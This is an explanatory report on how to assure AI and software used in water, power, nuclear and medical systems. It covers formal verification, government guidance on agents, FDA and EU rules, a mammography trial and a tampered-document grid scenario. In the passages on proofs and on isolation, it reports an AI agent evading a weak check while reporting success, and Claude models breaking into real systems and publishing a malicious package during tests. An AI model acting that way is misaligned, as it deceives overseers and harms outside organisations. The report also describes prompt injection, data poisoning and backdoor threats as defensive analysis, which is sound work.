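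The most relevant result for critical missions came in the autumn, when Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small teaching operating system kernel. The two MIT researchers used AI agents to write the proofs and finished in 102 days, including building their method from scratch. If both worked on it throughout, that is a little over half a person-year. The kernel has 6,657 lines and was not designed to be easy to verify. They found 11 bugs in it and one in the official mathematical description of the processor.

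This comparison with seL4's 20 person-years is rough. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had decades of other people's work to draw on, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. The two teams also proved different things. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved that even if someone runs an arbitrary, unverified program in a restricted mode, the kernel stays intact and the machine restarts correctly, which is close to what a waterworks needs. But they have not yet proved that one program can't read another's data, as the seL4 team did.

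The proofs also show only that the system never does anything forbidden, and a system that does nothing would meet that standard. This is a serious gap for a fallback that has four minutes to close a valve, because an attacker could cause a spill just by keeping the monitor from running. The usual remedy is a separate hardware timer that closes the valve if the monitor stops sending it a signal.

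Others have aimed for weaker properties across far more software. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs rule out crashes and memory errors only at 239 particular entry points, for inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, on a model of one kind of computer. They would remove many of the flaws that intruders rely on, but they don't show that a library's results are correct, so it could still calculate the wrong dose.

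The xv6 proof is about 1.6 million lines long, or some 240 for each line of the kernel, so nobody is going to read it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich say this doesn't matter because a proof checker has verified every step. That makes the checker part of the trusted computing base, and checkers have bugs too. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that AI agents are very good at finding flaws in Lean, the proof checker he created. Lean now comes with four additional checkers, so users can check a proof with all of them. Claude, under heavy supervision, wrote one of the new checkers and proved it consistent. Lean's official checker verified that proof, which is slightly circular. Another version of the new checker, written in a different programming language, protects against faults in the tools that built the first, since the two sets of tools are unlikely to share the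 same fault.

A correct proof can also prove the wrong thing. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents wrote security software together with its proofs, and some defects survived. One encoder was correct for only one of its possible settings. A routine for deriving secret keys had parts in the wrong order and still passed every check, because nobody had specified the order. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and what to assume. They work for a company that sells this kind of expertise, but these failures support their conclusion.

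Proofs about software are quickly becoming easier to produce, which helps most when the software's purpose is easy to state. An engineer can write "the level never exceeds 500 cm" as a formula, but nobody can yet do that for "the assistant gives good medical advice," so that property can't be proved however easy proofs become.

### What six cyber agencies advise for agents

Agents based on language models rarely have a measurable safe region, so the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies recommend much tighter limits in their May 2026 guidance. They write that organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never give it broad access, especially to critical systems. They also suggest checking whether a repetitive task is worth doing before buying an agent to do it.

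Much of their advice is about least privilege, which means giving each agent only the access its task requires. In one example, an agent that installs software updates can write to any file. Someone outside the privileged IT staff asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall's logs. Its permissions allow both, so it does both and destroys the records an investigator would need. If it could write only to the folders it updates, it could not delete the logs, whether or not the model recognised the request as suspicious.

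The agencies want a person to approve each action that is harmful or hard to undo before the agent takes it. Their examples are system resets, connections out of the network and the deletion of critical records. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Organisations should also be able to restore the system to an earlier state known to be good, and should keep agents from altering the logs.

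Appendix A lists what an organisation should have in place before it uses agents:

- strong authentication, and credentials that expire when a job is finished
- a closed-off, encrypted environment with limits on how fast requests can arrive
- checks that messages between components are recent and unaltered
- control over outside suppliers' components
- an analysis of likely attacks, and a plan for responding to incidents that staff regularly test

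Almost nothing on this list is specific to AI. A utility could start on all of it today and would be safer even if it never used an AI agent. One item is much harder to follow, because the agencies want organisations to include only components that the owner "fully understands". Taken literally, that would exclude every large language model, so they presumably mean that the owner should understand what a component can affect. They also set no passing standard, and they concede that weaknesses in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agents' security "nearly impossible", which explains why they rely so heavily on limits.

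An obvious objection is that such limits remove much of what makes agents useful. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the guidance came out as businesses were rushing to adopt agents to automate repetitive work. An agent that has to keep stopping for permission automates less of that work. The agencies don't dispute this, but they don't estimate how much usefulness would be lost.

How much time an agent saves when a person must approve its actions depends on the work. Suppose staff handle 200 requests a day at ten minutes each, and an agent could prepare all of them. If a person spends two minutes approving each request, the agent still saves staff 80% of their time. If only one request in ten is hard to undo and the rest need no approval, it saves 98%. But if a doctor has to spend eight minutes rereading the patient's notes before approving a change of drug, the saving on those requests falls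 to 20%. Approving the change in ten seconds without rereading the notes would save more time but provide almost no protection.

The reply is strongest for tasks that require speed. An agent that balances a power grid from second to second can't wait for a person to approve each action. For such tasks, a monitor that enforces a checked limit is a better safeguard than a person, and it allows the AI more authority. The agencies' rule doesn't explicitly allow for this, though one could argue that a task becomes low-risk once a reliable limit contains the worst harm the agent can do. The utility would then need evidence that the limit works.

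### Checking the isolation

A limit that exists only on paper may not contain an AI system. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the test environments to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and found no attempt at concealment. These incidents were separate from the UK AI Security Institute's July exercise, where testers had deliberately provided internet access.

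Like any other safety claim, the claim that a network is isolated needs testing, and the test is easy. Before a waterworks connects an AI to its valves, an engineer can sit at the AI's computer and try to reach an outside website, the office network and the monitor's settings. All three attempts should fail. With water in place of the chemical, the engineer should also send the monitor a command that would overfill the tank and check whether the valve closes in four minutes. The engineer should repeat both tests after every change to the network, because someone fixing an unrelated problem can open a connection without realising it.

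## Medicine: what must be shown before use

Unlike a waterworks, which can decide for itself how thoroughly to test an AI's isolation, the maker of a connected medical device must give the FDA evidence of the device's security before selling it. US law has required this since March 2023, but the requirement does not apply to much of the AI in hospitals, because that AI is not legally a device.

### What a device maker has to submit

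Congress created the requirement in December 2022 by adding section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section, published in the U.S. Code as *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, applies to any "cyber device", meaning one that includes software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats. The FDA interprets this definition broadly in its current guidance to makers, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), which covers even a device whose only connection is a USB port, because someone could use the port to put it online, on purpose or by accident.

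The law requires a maker to submit a software bill of materials, which lists every software component in the device, and a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale. The maker must also have processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure. It must issue patches on a regular schedule, and as soon as possible for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks. The FDA's guidance explains what evidence the agency expects, but it is not binding, and a maker may meet the law in some other way.

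| Evidence | What the FDA looks for |
|---|---|
| Threat model | How someone could attack the device, from its supply chain to its disposal, assuming that the attacker controls the hospital's network |
| Security risk assessment | How easily an attacker could exploit each weakness, and what limits the harm |
| Software bill of materials | Each component, the date its support ends and its known vulnerabilities |
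| Test results | Responses to malformed inputs, scans for known flaws, and attempted break-ins, with the testers' methods, independence and time spent |
| Patching plan | Who watches for new flaws, how long a patch takes to develop and how quickly it reaches devices |

The FDA writes that no device "is, or can be, completely secure", and a maker can sell one with known vulnerabilities if it assesses each of them and controls the risk. The exception is flaws that attackers are already using, which makers should design out. The agency considers it impossible to calculate the likelihood of an attack from past data, so it asks instead how easily someone could exploit a weakness. Makers therefore don't have to invent a probability, but reviewers must decide when a weakness is too easy to exploit.

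The FDA puts an electronic submission on hold if its cybersecurity section lacks accurate answers or the relevant attachments, according to the agency's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. If the evidence is present but weak, the agency can refuse to clear the device. FDA guidance gives the example of nursing-station alarm software that lacks the encryption needed against a newly identified threat. The FDA would ask for more data and, if the data were inadequate, would probably find that the software was not equivalent to the product already on the market. After a device is sold, its maker commits a prohibited act under federal law if it fails to maintain its security processes or supply the required patches.

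The February 2026 edition of the guidance changed little from the previous one. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the revisions included aligning the text with a new rule on manufacturers' quality systems.

This is close to the test of evidence proposed earlier for deciding when use is a safety failure, and it shows that a regulator can apply such a test without demanding perfection. But the law applies only when a maker submits an application, so an infusion pump that the FDA cleared in 2015 has not had to meet it unless its maker has since changed the pump enough to need a new application.

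### Threats specific to AI

The FDA's main document on AI-enabled devices is a draft from January 2025. Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* lists the threats named in the draft, including data poisoning, inputs crafted to deceive a model, theft of the model or of details about its training data, and manipulation that makes its performance drift. Prompt injection is not on the list. The draft is still not final. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027.

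FDA reviewers have not waited for the final version. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* reports a "dramatic increase" in the agency's security questions about AI devices, including questions about poisoned data. Hogan Lovells is a law firm that advises device makers, so it sees many of these exchanges but also profits from clients' worry about them. The defences it attributes to the agency include digital fingerprints for training data, which can't reveal data that was already poisoned when the maker collected it.

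The FDA has so far only raised questions about generative AI. It published a discussion paper on 18 August 2026, and its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper does not change policy. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that the paper's approach would rate a device's risk by the consequences of a wrong output and by how much the device does on its own. The scale for autonomy runs from giving information without directing anyone, to directing an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to full autonomy.

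Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reported that the FDA is also considering testing such devices roughly as medicine tests doctors, with exams, supervised practice and periodic re-evaluation. This seems a reasonable way to look for ordinary mistakes in a system with too many possible inputs to test them all. It is a weaker defence against attackers, because a provider can change a model overnight after it passes, and a model with a backdoor could pass every exam that does not contain the trigger.

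Another idea in the paper is to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz thinks the agency has been reluctant to do this in practice. Monitoring can detect a gradual fall in accuracy before many patients suffer, but an attack may do most of its harm on the first day. This approach therefore makes more sense when the risk is accidental failure, or when a device has a separate limit on what an attacker could make it do.

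Many of these devices will use a general-purpose model from another company. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the device maker would have to evaluate the finished product, and that the model's developer could choose to give the FDA confidential information about the model. If the developer declined, the device maker would be responsible for a part it could not inspect. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that more than 500 comments had been submitted. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing hospitals and doctors want developers to be responsible for safety because developers are best placed to evaluate their tools. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical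 Device Framework* (2026) that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools.

### Software outside the device rules

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports a clinician's decision is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work from ordinary medical information such as a patient's notes, and it must make its recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient. The professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its reading of these conditions and said it would not enforce device rules against some tools that offer a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

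An AI that reads mammograms is therefore a device. An assistant that writes up a consultation usually is not, because it does administrative work. General chatbots are also outside the FDA's remit, even though people ask them about their symptoms. According to MedTech Dive, many companies deliberately build generative tools that fall outside regulation. One lawyer it interviewed described them as "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". The agency also runs a pilot, TEMPO, that exempts participating companies from authorisation before sale while they collect data from real use. One participant provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone, using an AI voice.

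Section 524B doesn't apply to unregulated software, so its makers don't have to give the FDA a threat model or patching plan. Privacy law still requires hospitals to protect patients' records, but it doesn't require anyone to show that a tool's output is safe to act on. An attacker could tamper with a note-writing assistant so that it sometimes leaves out allergies. The assistant never recommends a treatment, but a doctor who later reads the note may prescribe penicillin to a patient with a life-threatening allergy to it.

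The boundary depends on what the software is for and whether a professional can check it, which have little to do with how easily someone could attack it. The condition that a doctor can review the reasons behind a recommendation gives some protection against a clumsy attack, but much less against a forged guideline, because the doctor who checks those reasons will find the forgery cited as support.

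Congress could move the boundary. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants separate rules for AI that academic medical centres build for themselves, lighter than the full rules for commercial devices. Without waiting for Congress, a hospital can demand the documents in the table above from any supplier, whatever the product's legal status, and buy from someone else if the supplier refuses.

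### The European rules

The EU regulates a wider range of software. Under its Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, an independent body must generally review software before sale if its maker intends it to inform decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The regulation does not exempt tools whose reasoning a doctor can check. Makers must consider information security when developing the software and tell hospitals what minimum protections their networks need. As in the United States, the rules mostly do not cover general chatbots and simple note-takers, because their makers do not claim a medical purpose.

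The EU's AI Act classes AI in medical devices that need independent review as high-risk, and requires high-risk systems to resist data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err. These requirements do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The Cyber Resilience Act does not impose security requirements on medical devices in the meantime, because it excludes them.

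A hospital in Europe can today buy an AI scan reader that has passed an independent review, but no law in force sets out how well it must resist poisoning. The delay has some benefit, because makers and reviewers need technical standards before they can apply the duties consistently. But hospitals will keep installing these tools during the 20 months before the rules apply.

### Deaths during ransomware attacks

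The best evidence that insecure hospital computers kill people comes from ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) matches a database of attacks on American hospitals to the records of Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. It compares patients already in hospital when an attack began with patients at other times and in hospitals that were not attacked. About 3 in 100 such patients normally die in hospital, and about 4 in 100 died during an attack. The paper estimates that attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021.

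Looking at patients already admitted was a good choice, because a hospital under attack turns away ambulances, and the patients who still arrive may be sicker or healthier than usual. But there were few deaths, so the estimate is uncertain. The estimate also leaves out younger patients and anyone who died because an ambulance had to drive farther.

Attacks affect neighbouring hospitals too. In *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023) studied two San Diego emergency departments during a month-long attack on a nearby health system in 2021. Confirmed strokes at the two departments rose from 22 in the four weeks before the attack to 47 during it. These findings show why a hospital's plan to send patients elsewhere may fail if the same attack also reaches the hospitals next door. However, this was one episode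 in one city, and the paper does not show that more patients died.

Individual deaths are harder to attribute to cyberattacks. The FDA's guidance cites a 2020 cyberattack on a German hospital that forced patients to go elsewhere. One woman died after being diverted, but prosecutors concluded that the delay had not caused her death. In London, the trust that runs King's College Hospital found that a long wait for a blood test result, caused by a 2024 cyberattack on its laboratory supplier, was one of several factors in a patient's death.

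None of these attacks came through AI or altered an AI's advice. The studies support the claim that suddenly losing computers kills patients, so they also support requiring hospitals to be able to work without any AI they come to depend on. They are poor evidence that adding an AI tool makes an attack more likely.

### The MASAI breast screening trial

The evidence for using AI is unusually good in breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this double reading or to screening with AI. The AI scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on high-scoring scans.

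Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI)* that screening with AI found 338 cancers among 53,043 women (6.4 per 1,000), while double reading found 262 among 52,872 (5.0 per 1,000). False alarms were about equally common in both groups, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI.

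Some cancers found by screening would never have harmed the patient, so finding more is not always a benefit. The trial's final results therefore focused on interval cancers, which appear between screenings and tend to be more dangerous. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000. The rate with AI was 12% lower, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial met its aim of showing that AI was not more than 20% worse, but it did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, and it did not measure deaths.

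At these rates, a service that screens 100,000 women a year would find about 140 more cancers at screening with the AI and have perhaps 20 fewer interval cancers. Postponing the AI for a year would probably forgo these benefits. They are large enough that a delay needs a good reason, though nobody can yet estimate how many lives would be saved.

### An image reader that a radiologist checks

A screening service that wants to use AI as MASAI did has strong evidence of benefit, but the trial did not test the system under attack. If someone tampered with the model so that it gave every scan a low score, no scan would get a second reader, and the only radiologist reading each scan would see a falsely reassuring score.

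*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how well radiologists guard against an AI's errors. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level rated about 80% of scans correctly. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 20% for inexperienced radiologists and 46% for the most experienced. The radiologists knew it was a study, and rating a scan on a scale is not quite the same as deciding whether to call a woman back. Still, a check by a radiologist who has already seen the AI's answer is clearly much weaker than an independent opinion.

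If a compromised model made radiologists miss half of the cancers that double reading would find, a service screening 100,000 women a year would miss about 21 of them a month. The AI normally finds 12 more cancers a month than double reading does, so one month of this attack would cancel a little under two months of benefit. The calculation treats every cancer alike, but it suggests that how soon the staff notice matters most.

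The service could run a few dozen old scans with known results through the system every morning and after each update. It could also track the share of scans that score 10, which should change little from week to week, and have a radiologist read a random sample without seeing the score. These checks would quickly reveal an attack that affected every patient, but not one aimed at a single woman. The service should also get the maker's security evidence and show that it can return to double reading. It could lose that ability if it cut staff to match the trial's lower workload, because radiologists would then have to do about 80% more readings to return to double reading.

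Once these measures are in place, a ban until the whole stack is secure would be hard to justify. Most of them take weeks to arrange, and the service loses a proven benefit while it waits.

### An agent that sends medication orders

A hospital might want an agent that reads patients' notes and messages, drafts medication orders and sends them to the pharmacy. The agent's legal status is unclear, since the FDA's discussion paper suggests only that some agents may be devices and others not. No trial like MASAI has shown that such an agent improves patients' health. The nearest evidence comes from Utah's prescription pilot, whose early results imply that without the company's doctors, about 6 or 7 in every 100 requests would have led to a renewal that a doctor would not have approved. Many of those renewals may have been harmless, but the published figures don't show how many.

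Unlike the image reader, the agent is also exposed to prompt injection. The hospital would need at least the following before it let the agent send orders alone:

- a trial in which the agent drafts orders without sending them while doctors prescribe as usual, with reviewers grading each difference by the harm it could do
- attacks by outside testers who adapt their planted instructions to the agent's defences
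- a separate program that checks each order for dose, allergies and interactions, using records the agent can't edit
- a rehearsal in which staff prescribe for a full day with the agent switched off

All of this still leaves a gap, because the separate program can stop a dose that is too high but can't check whether a drug is the right one. An attacker could have the agent cancel a patient's blood thinner, which breaks no dose limit and might cause a stroke days later. A rule that blocked all cancellations would also be dangerous, because doctors often have to stop a drug quickly. Nobody can yet write a rule that separates good changes in treatment from bad ones.

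The argument for banning premature use is persuasive here. If an agent may start, change or stop any drug without a doctor's approval, nothing reliably limits what it can do, and its benefit is unproven. The hospital can get much of the benefit by letting the agent draft orders that a doctor reads and signs. Withholding full autonomy would therefore mostly take up doctors' time rather than endanger patients' lives.

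The case for a ban is weaker if the agent can do less. Some patients run out of tablets while they wait for a renewal. An agent could help them even if the pharmacy accepted only exact copies of recent orders from it, for a short list of drugs and a limited number of times. An attacker who controlled the agent could still delay a renewal or renew a drug a doctor meant to stop, but could not get a made-up order accepted. The hospital could test that restriction in an afternoon by trying to send one.

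## Power, water and industrial control: what must be shown before use

In the United States, the maker of a connected drug pump has to show the FDA that the device is secure before selling it. No similar requirement applies to a pump that supplies a city with water, or to an AI that controls it. Electricity and nuclear power have binding rules, but regulators wrote most of them before people considered using language models in control rooms. For other industries, the fullest official advice is a set of voluntary principles that nine government agencies published in December 2025.

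### Why industrial equipment is harder to secure

Operational technology often runs for decades, and its designers did not expect anyone to attack it over a network. John Strand, who owns a security company, says that operators can't easily replace many of these systems and sometimes can't isolate them from the rest of the network without serious operational problems (quoted in The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*).

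Patching is slow too. In an office, the security team can install an urgent update overnight. The Cloud Security Alliance's *You Can't Patch a Running Plant* says that in a plant, the operations, safety and maintenance staff, and often the quality and compliance teams, have to agree before anyone touches a system. If the plant stops for maintenance only once a year, a patch that misses the shutdown may wait another 12 months.

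Many controllers also work to strict deadlines. A relay that protects a power line from a short circuit typically has to act within about a tenth of a second, so a correct decision that takes two seconds comes too late. These deadlines rule out some security measures, because inspecting every message could delay the one that trips the relay.

When something goes wrong, the damage is physical, and operators cannot fix a burnt-out transformer by restoring a backup, as a company can with deleted files.

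A lot of operational technology (OT) lacks even basic protection. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) describes recent attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Much of the affected equipment should not have been on the internet, had a default password or none, and shared a network with unrelated computers. For a waterworks in that condition, fixing these problems is cheaper and more urgent than evaluating an AI.

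### The principles of December 2025

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the joint work of agencies from seven countries, including America's FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It tells operators to ask first whether an established technology would do the job instead of AI. It also tells them to compare the options on security, performance, complexity, cost and safety, and to check that they have the staff to maintain an AI system.

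The agencies illustrate this with a fictional company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company sets targets in advance: 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in the equipment's overall effectiveness. It also limits the data to 80% of network capacity. These are good tests of whether the tool is worth buying, but they don't adequately test its safety, because the only risk mentioned in the example is that staff might replace a part too early. The company sets no limit on how many failures the AI may miss, a number an attacker would try to increase.

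If the company goes ahead, it should first test the AI away from the live plant. Engineers can begin with a rough simulation, then move to a realistic test system, which may include real controllers connected to a simulated process. They should try the AI in the plant only after these tests, and keep testing it there. The agencies add "if possible" to one of these recommendations, presumably because many small utilities have no spare equipment to test on.

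The agencies prefer the plant to push data out to the AI, so that the AI never needs standing access to the plant's network. Suppose a waterworks copies its pump readings every minute to a server outside the control network, and an AI there predicts which pumps will need repair. If the link carries data only outward, an attacker who takes over the AI can mislead the maintenance staff but can't send a command to a pump. However, the outside server now holds information about the plant. Network diagrams and descriptions of the control logic would help someone plan an attack, so the waterworks should send only what the prediction requires.

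For AI that does control equipment, the agencies advise operators to limit what it does without a human in the loop, because a problem can escalate before staff notice it. They also advise operators to set thresholds at which the plant goes back to running without AI, either manually or with conventional automation, but leave the choice of thresholds to each operator. In the generator example, a sensible threshold might be the first failure the AI misses, after which the plant would return to fixed maintenance dates. Staff have to measure the AI's performance with something other than the AI, because a compromised system could report that it was performing well.

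Operators should also compare the number of false alarms with real problems. Suppose a company has 1,000 pumps, of which five will fail next month. An AI detects four of those five and wrongly flags 2% of the healthy pumps, or about 20. Only one alarm in six is real, although a 2% error rate sounds low. Staff who inspect five healthy pumps for each faulty one may start to ignore the alarms, and an attacker could encourage this by triggering more false ones.

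The guidance is firmest about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. It gives this advice because the models may be unreliable and can produce plausible falsehoods, so the advice would apply even if nobody attacked them. The agencies use "safety" to mean the prevention of physical harm. A model may therefore summarise maintenance reports but should not decide whether to shut down a boiler. The guidance is less clear about a model that advises an engineer who then makes the decision.

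A plant can also acquire AI without choosing to, because suppliers now build it into some industrial devices, and the AI may need an internet connection to work. The agencies want buyers to demand a list of the software in each product, an explanation of where any AI model runs, and the ability to turn the AI features off. They also want staff to keep the skills to check the AI's output by other means, such as a separate temperature sensor. That may get harder, since CyberScoop reported that many power and water companies are losing skilled workers to retirement.

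The document states that it imposes no requirements, so a utility can ignore it without breaking any law. Its contributors included the oil company BP and several firms that sell security products. Rob Demain, a security executive at e2e-assure, thought protection was already lagging behind the use of AI. He said in Industrial News' *CISA sets AI red lines for OT* that the industry was "far from being able to secure it in IT, let alone OT", although he also said that few industrial companies had adopted AI so far.

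### Binding rules for the American grid

Large electricity companies in the United States must follow the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves and can enforce them. The standards require a company to list the computer systems that matter to the grid, rate each by the harm its loss could do, control access to it, and test changes to it.

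FERC's staff published lessons from their latest audits on 13 October 2026. *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, by the utility consultancy Ampyx Cyber, reports that auditors found AI tools increasingly embedded in networks that the standards cover. Companies generally had the tools under control but differed in how they handled the tools' access. The staff dealt with this under existing rules on access to critical systems and sensitive information about them. An AI tool that can read a substation's network diagram therefore raises the same compliance issue as a contractor who can read it.

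The rules on changes fit AI less well. A company must record a baseline for each covered system, such as its software versions and open connections, and check any departure from it. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* points out that a supplier can update a model, and so change the advice an operator sees, without altering anything in the baseline. An employee might also connect an approved tool to a new data source. Either change may bypass the company's approval process.

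The auditors also found a problem that did not involve AI but is likely to arise with it. Several power plant operators had each rated their own systems as low impact, but an affiliate or outside firm monitored and controlled several of these companies' plants from a single point. Together, those plants met the criteria for medium impact, which brings stricter rules. If a dozen small companies let the same AI service decide when their batteries charge, each could likewise consider its own systems low impact, even though one attack on the service could reach all of them.

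The CIP standards are about keeping intruders out. They don't require a company to show that an AI's advice is correct or that staff could spot bad advice, so a company could comply with all of them and still run an assistant that recommends dangerous actions.

### Nuclear regulation asks for an argument

Under the safety-case system that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) enforces, an operator must justify any change that could affect safety, whatever technology the change involves. This requirement covers AI without any new law.

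AI makes the justification difficult to write. In ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), the safety consultancy Adelard found the regulator's principles strong but thought the guidance beneath them would need interpretation before anyone could apply it to machine learning. For software in safety systems, for example, ONR expects two "legs" of evidence. One is that the developer followed excellent practices, and the other is that people independent of the developer have checked the finished product. Both would be hard to provide for a general-purpose language model, since its developer did not build it to nuclear standards and nobody can test it thoroughly enough.

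Adelard returned to the subject in a second study for the regulator, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026). Adelard is optimistic about benefits such as robots that clean up old sites and software that predicts when parts need maintenance. But it warns that developers rarely specify exactly how an AI should behave, which makes it hard to analyse the hazards or know what to test for. It recommends assessing the whole system, including the people who supervise the AI and any separate monitor, before assessing the AI itself.

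The study effectively rules out AI that keeps learning while it runs. An operator would have to show that every change the system could make to its own behaviour was safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases. AI may be easier to introduce in design and maintenance, where engineers have a better chance of checking its output before anyone acts on it.

Adelard also expects off-the-shelf products to contain more and more code written by language models. A nuclear operator that installed no AI could still end up depending on such code, and its safety case would have to cover the code's quality.

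The nuclear approach suits AI better than a list of security controls because it makes the operator explain why the whole arrangement is safe. But both the operator and the regulator need specialists with time to argue about a single site, and a regulator could not give that much attention to each of America's thousands of waterworks.

### Proposals made in 2026

NERC's most advanced new standards concern AI as a consumer of electricity. They would apply to computing sites that draw at least 50 megawatts and connect to the grid at 100 kilovolts or more, according to Walton (2026) in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*. A site that large can disturb the grid if it suddenly stops drawing power. NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November, according to Patel (2026) in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*. The standards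 would help prevent outages, but they cover a data centre's electrical behaviour, not the advice that a model running there gives to a control room.

In October, the OT Cyber Coalition asked CISA to issue a binding directive on OT at federal agencies. Greig reports that civilian agencies use more than 8,000 buildings, including hospitals and laboratories, with automated power, water and access systems. New rules might not be enough, since government auditors found that agencies had not taken security steps that were already required (Starks, 2026, *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT*). The directive also would not apply to the town waterworks that attackers hit this year.

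*The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, the coalition's November report to Congress and the administration, makes 18 recommendations on basic security, AI-enabled defence, and the ability to keep working during a disruption. The IT Nerd reports that they include stronger secure-design requirements for manufacturers, protection for equipment that can't be patched, and more money for poorer utilities. These measures would not determine what a utility has to show before it gives an AI control of anything.

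### A control-room assistant with a tampered document

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes a hypothetical AI tool of the kind that existing rules handle badly. A grid operator buys an assistant, based on a large AI model, that helps staff diagnose faults and plan maintenance by looking things up in engineering manuals, incident tickets, notes on the layout of the grid and suppliers' advisories. An attacker alters one of these sources. During a busy shift, the assistant recommends an unsafe action that looks consistent with procedure, and a tired engineer accepts it.

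Suppose two power lines, A and B, supply a city. Line B can safely carry 900 amperes, but an attacker has changed a supplier's advisory to give its limit as 1,200. Line A develops a minor fault, and the AI assistant, relying on the false limit, suggests switching it off for inspection. Doing so raises the current on line B to 1,100 amperes, so line B heats up and sags. If it touches a tree, the protective equipment will disconnect it and black out the city.

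Suppose line B can withstand the overload for 15 minutes. Thapa and colleagues argue that researchers usually measure how accurately a system detects trouble, while a control room needs to know how long it takes to contain it. They break that time into seven steps:

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Notice the overload alarm | 1 |
| Check that the alarm is real | 2 |
| Work out the cause | 4 |
| Reach the supervisor | 2 |
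| Approve a response | 1 |
| Switch line A back on | 2 |
| Confirm that the current on line B has fallen | 1 |
| Total | 13 |

The staff have two minutes to spare. But if they ask the assistant about the alarm, it will look up the false limit and tell them that line B is fine. Taking three minutes to decide whether the alarm or the assistant is right would be enough to cause the blackout. If the alarm's limit comes from the same advisory, the alarm will not sound.

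Thapa and colleagues argue that classifying the attack as data poisoning or a compromised supplier, as a conventional analysis would, does not explain how one false document leads to a blackout. That also depends on which other tools reuse the document, how much time the staff have and whether they can work without the assistant. The scenario is hypothetical, and the paper is a review of 226 sources, not an experiment.

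### An assurance case for the assistant

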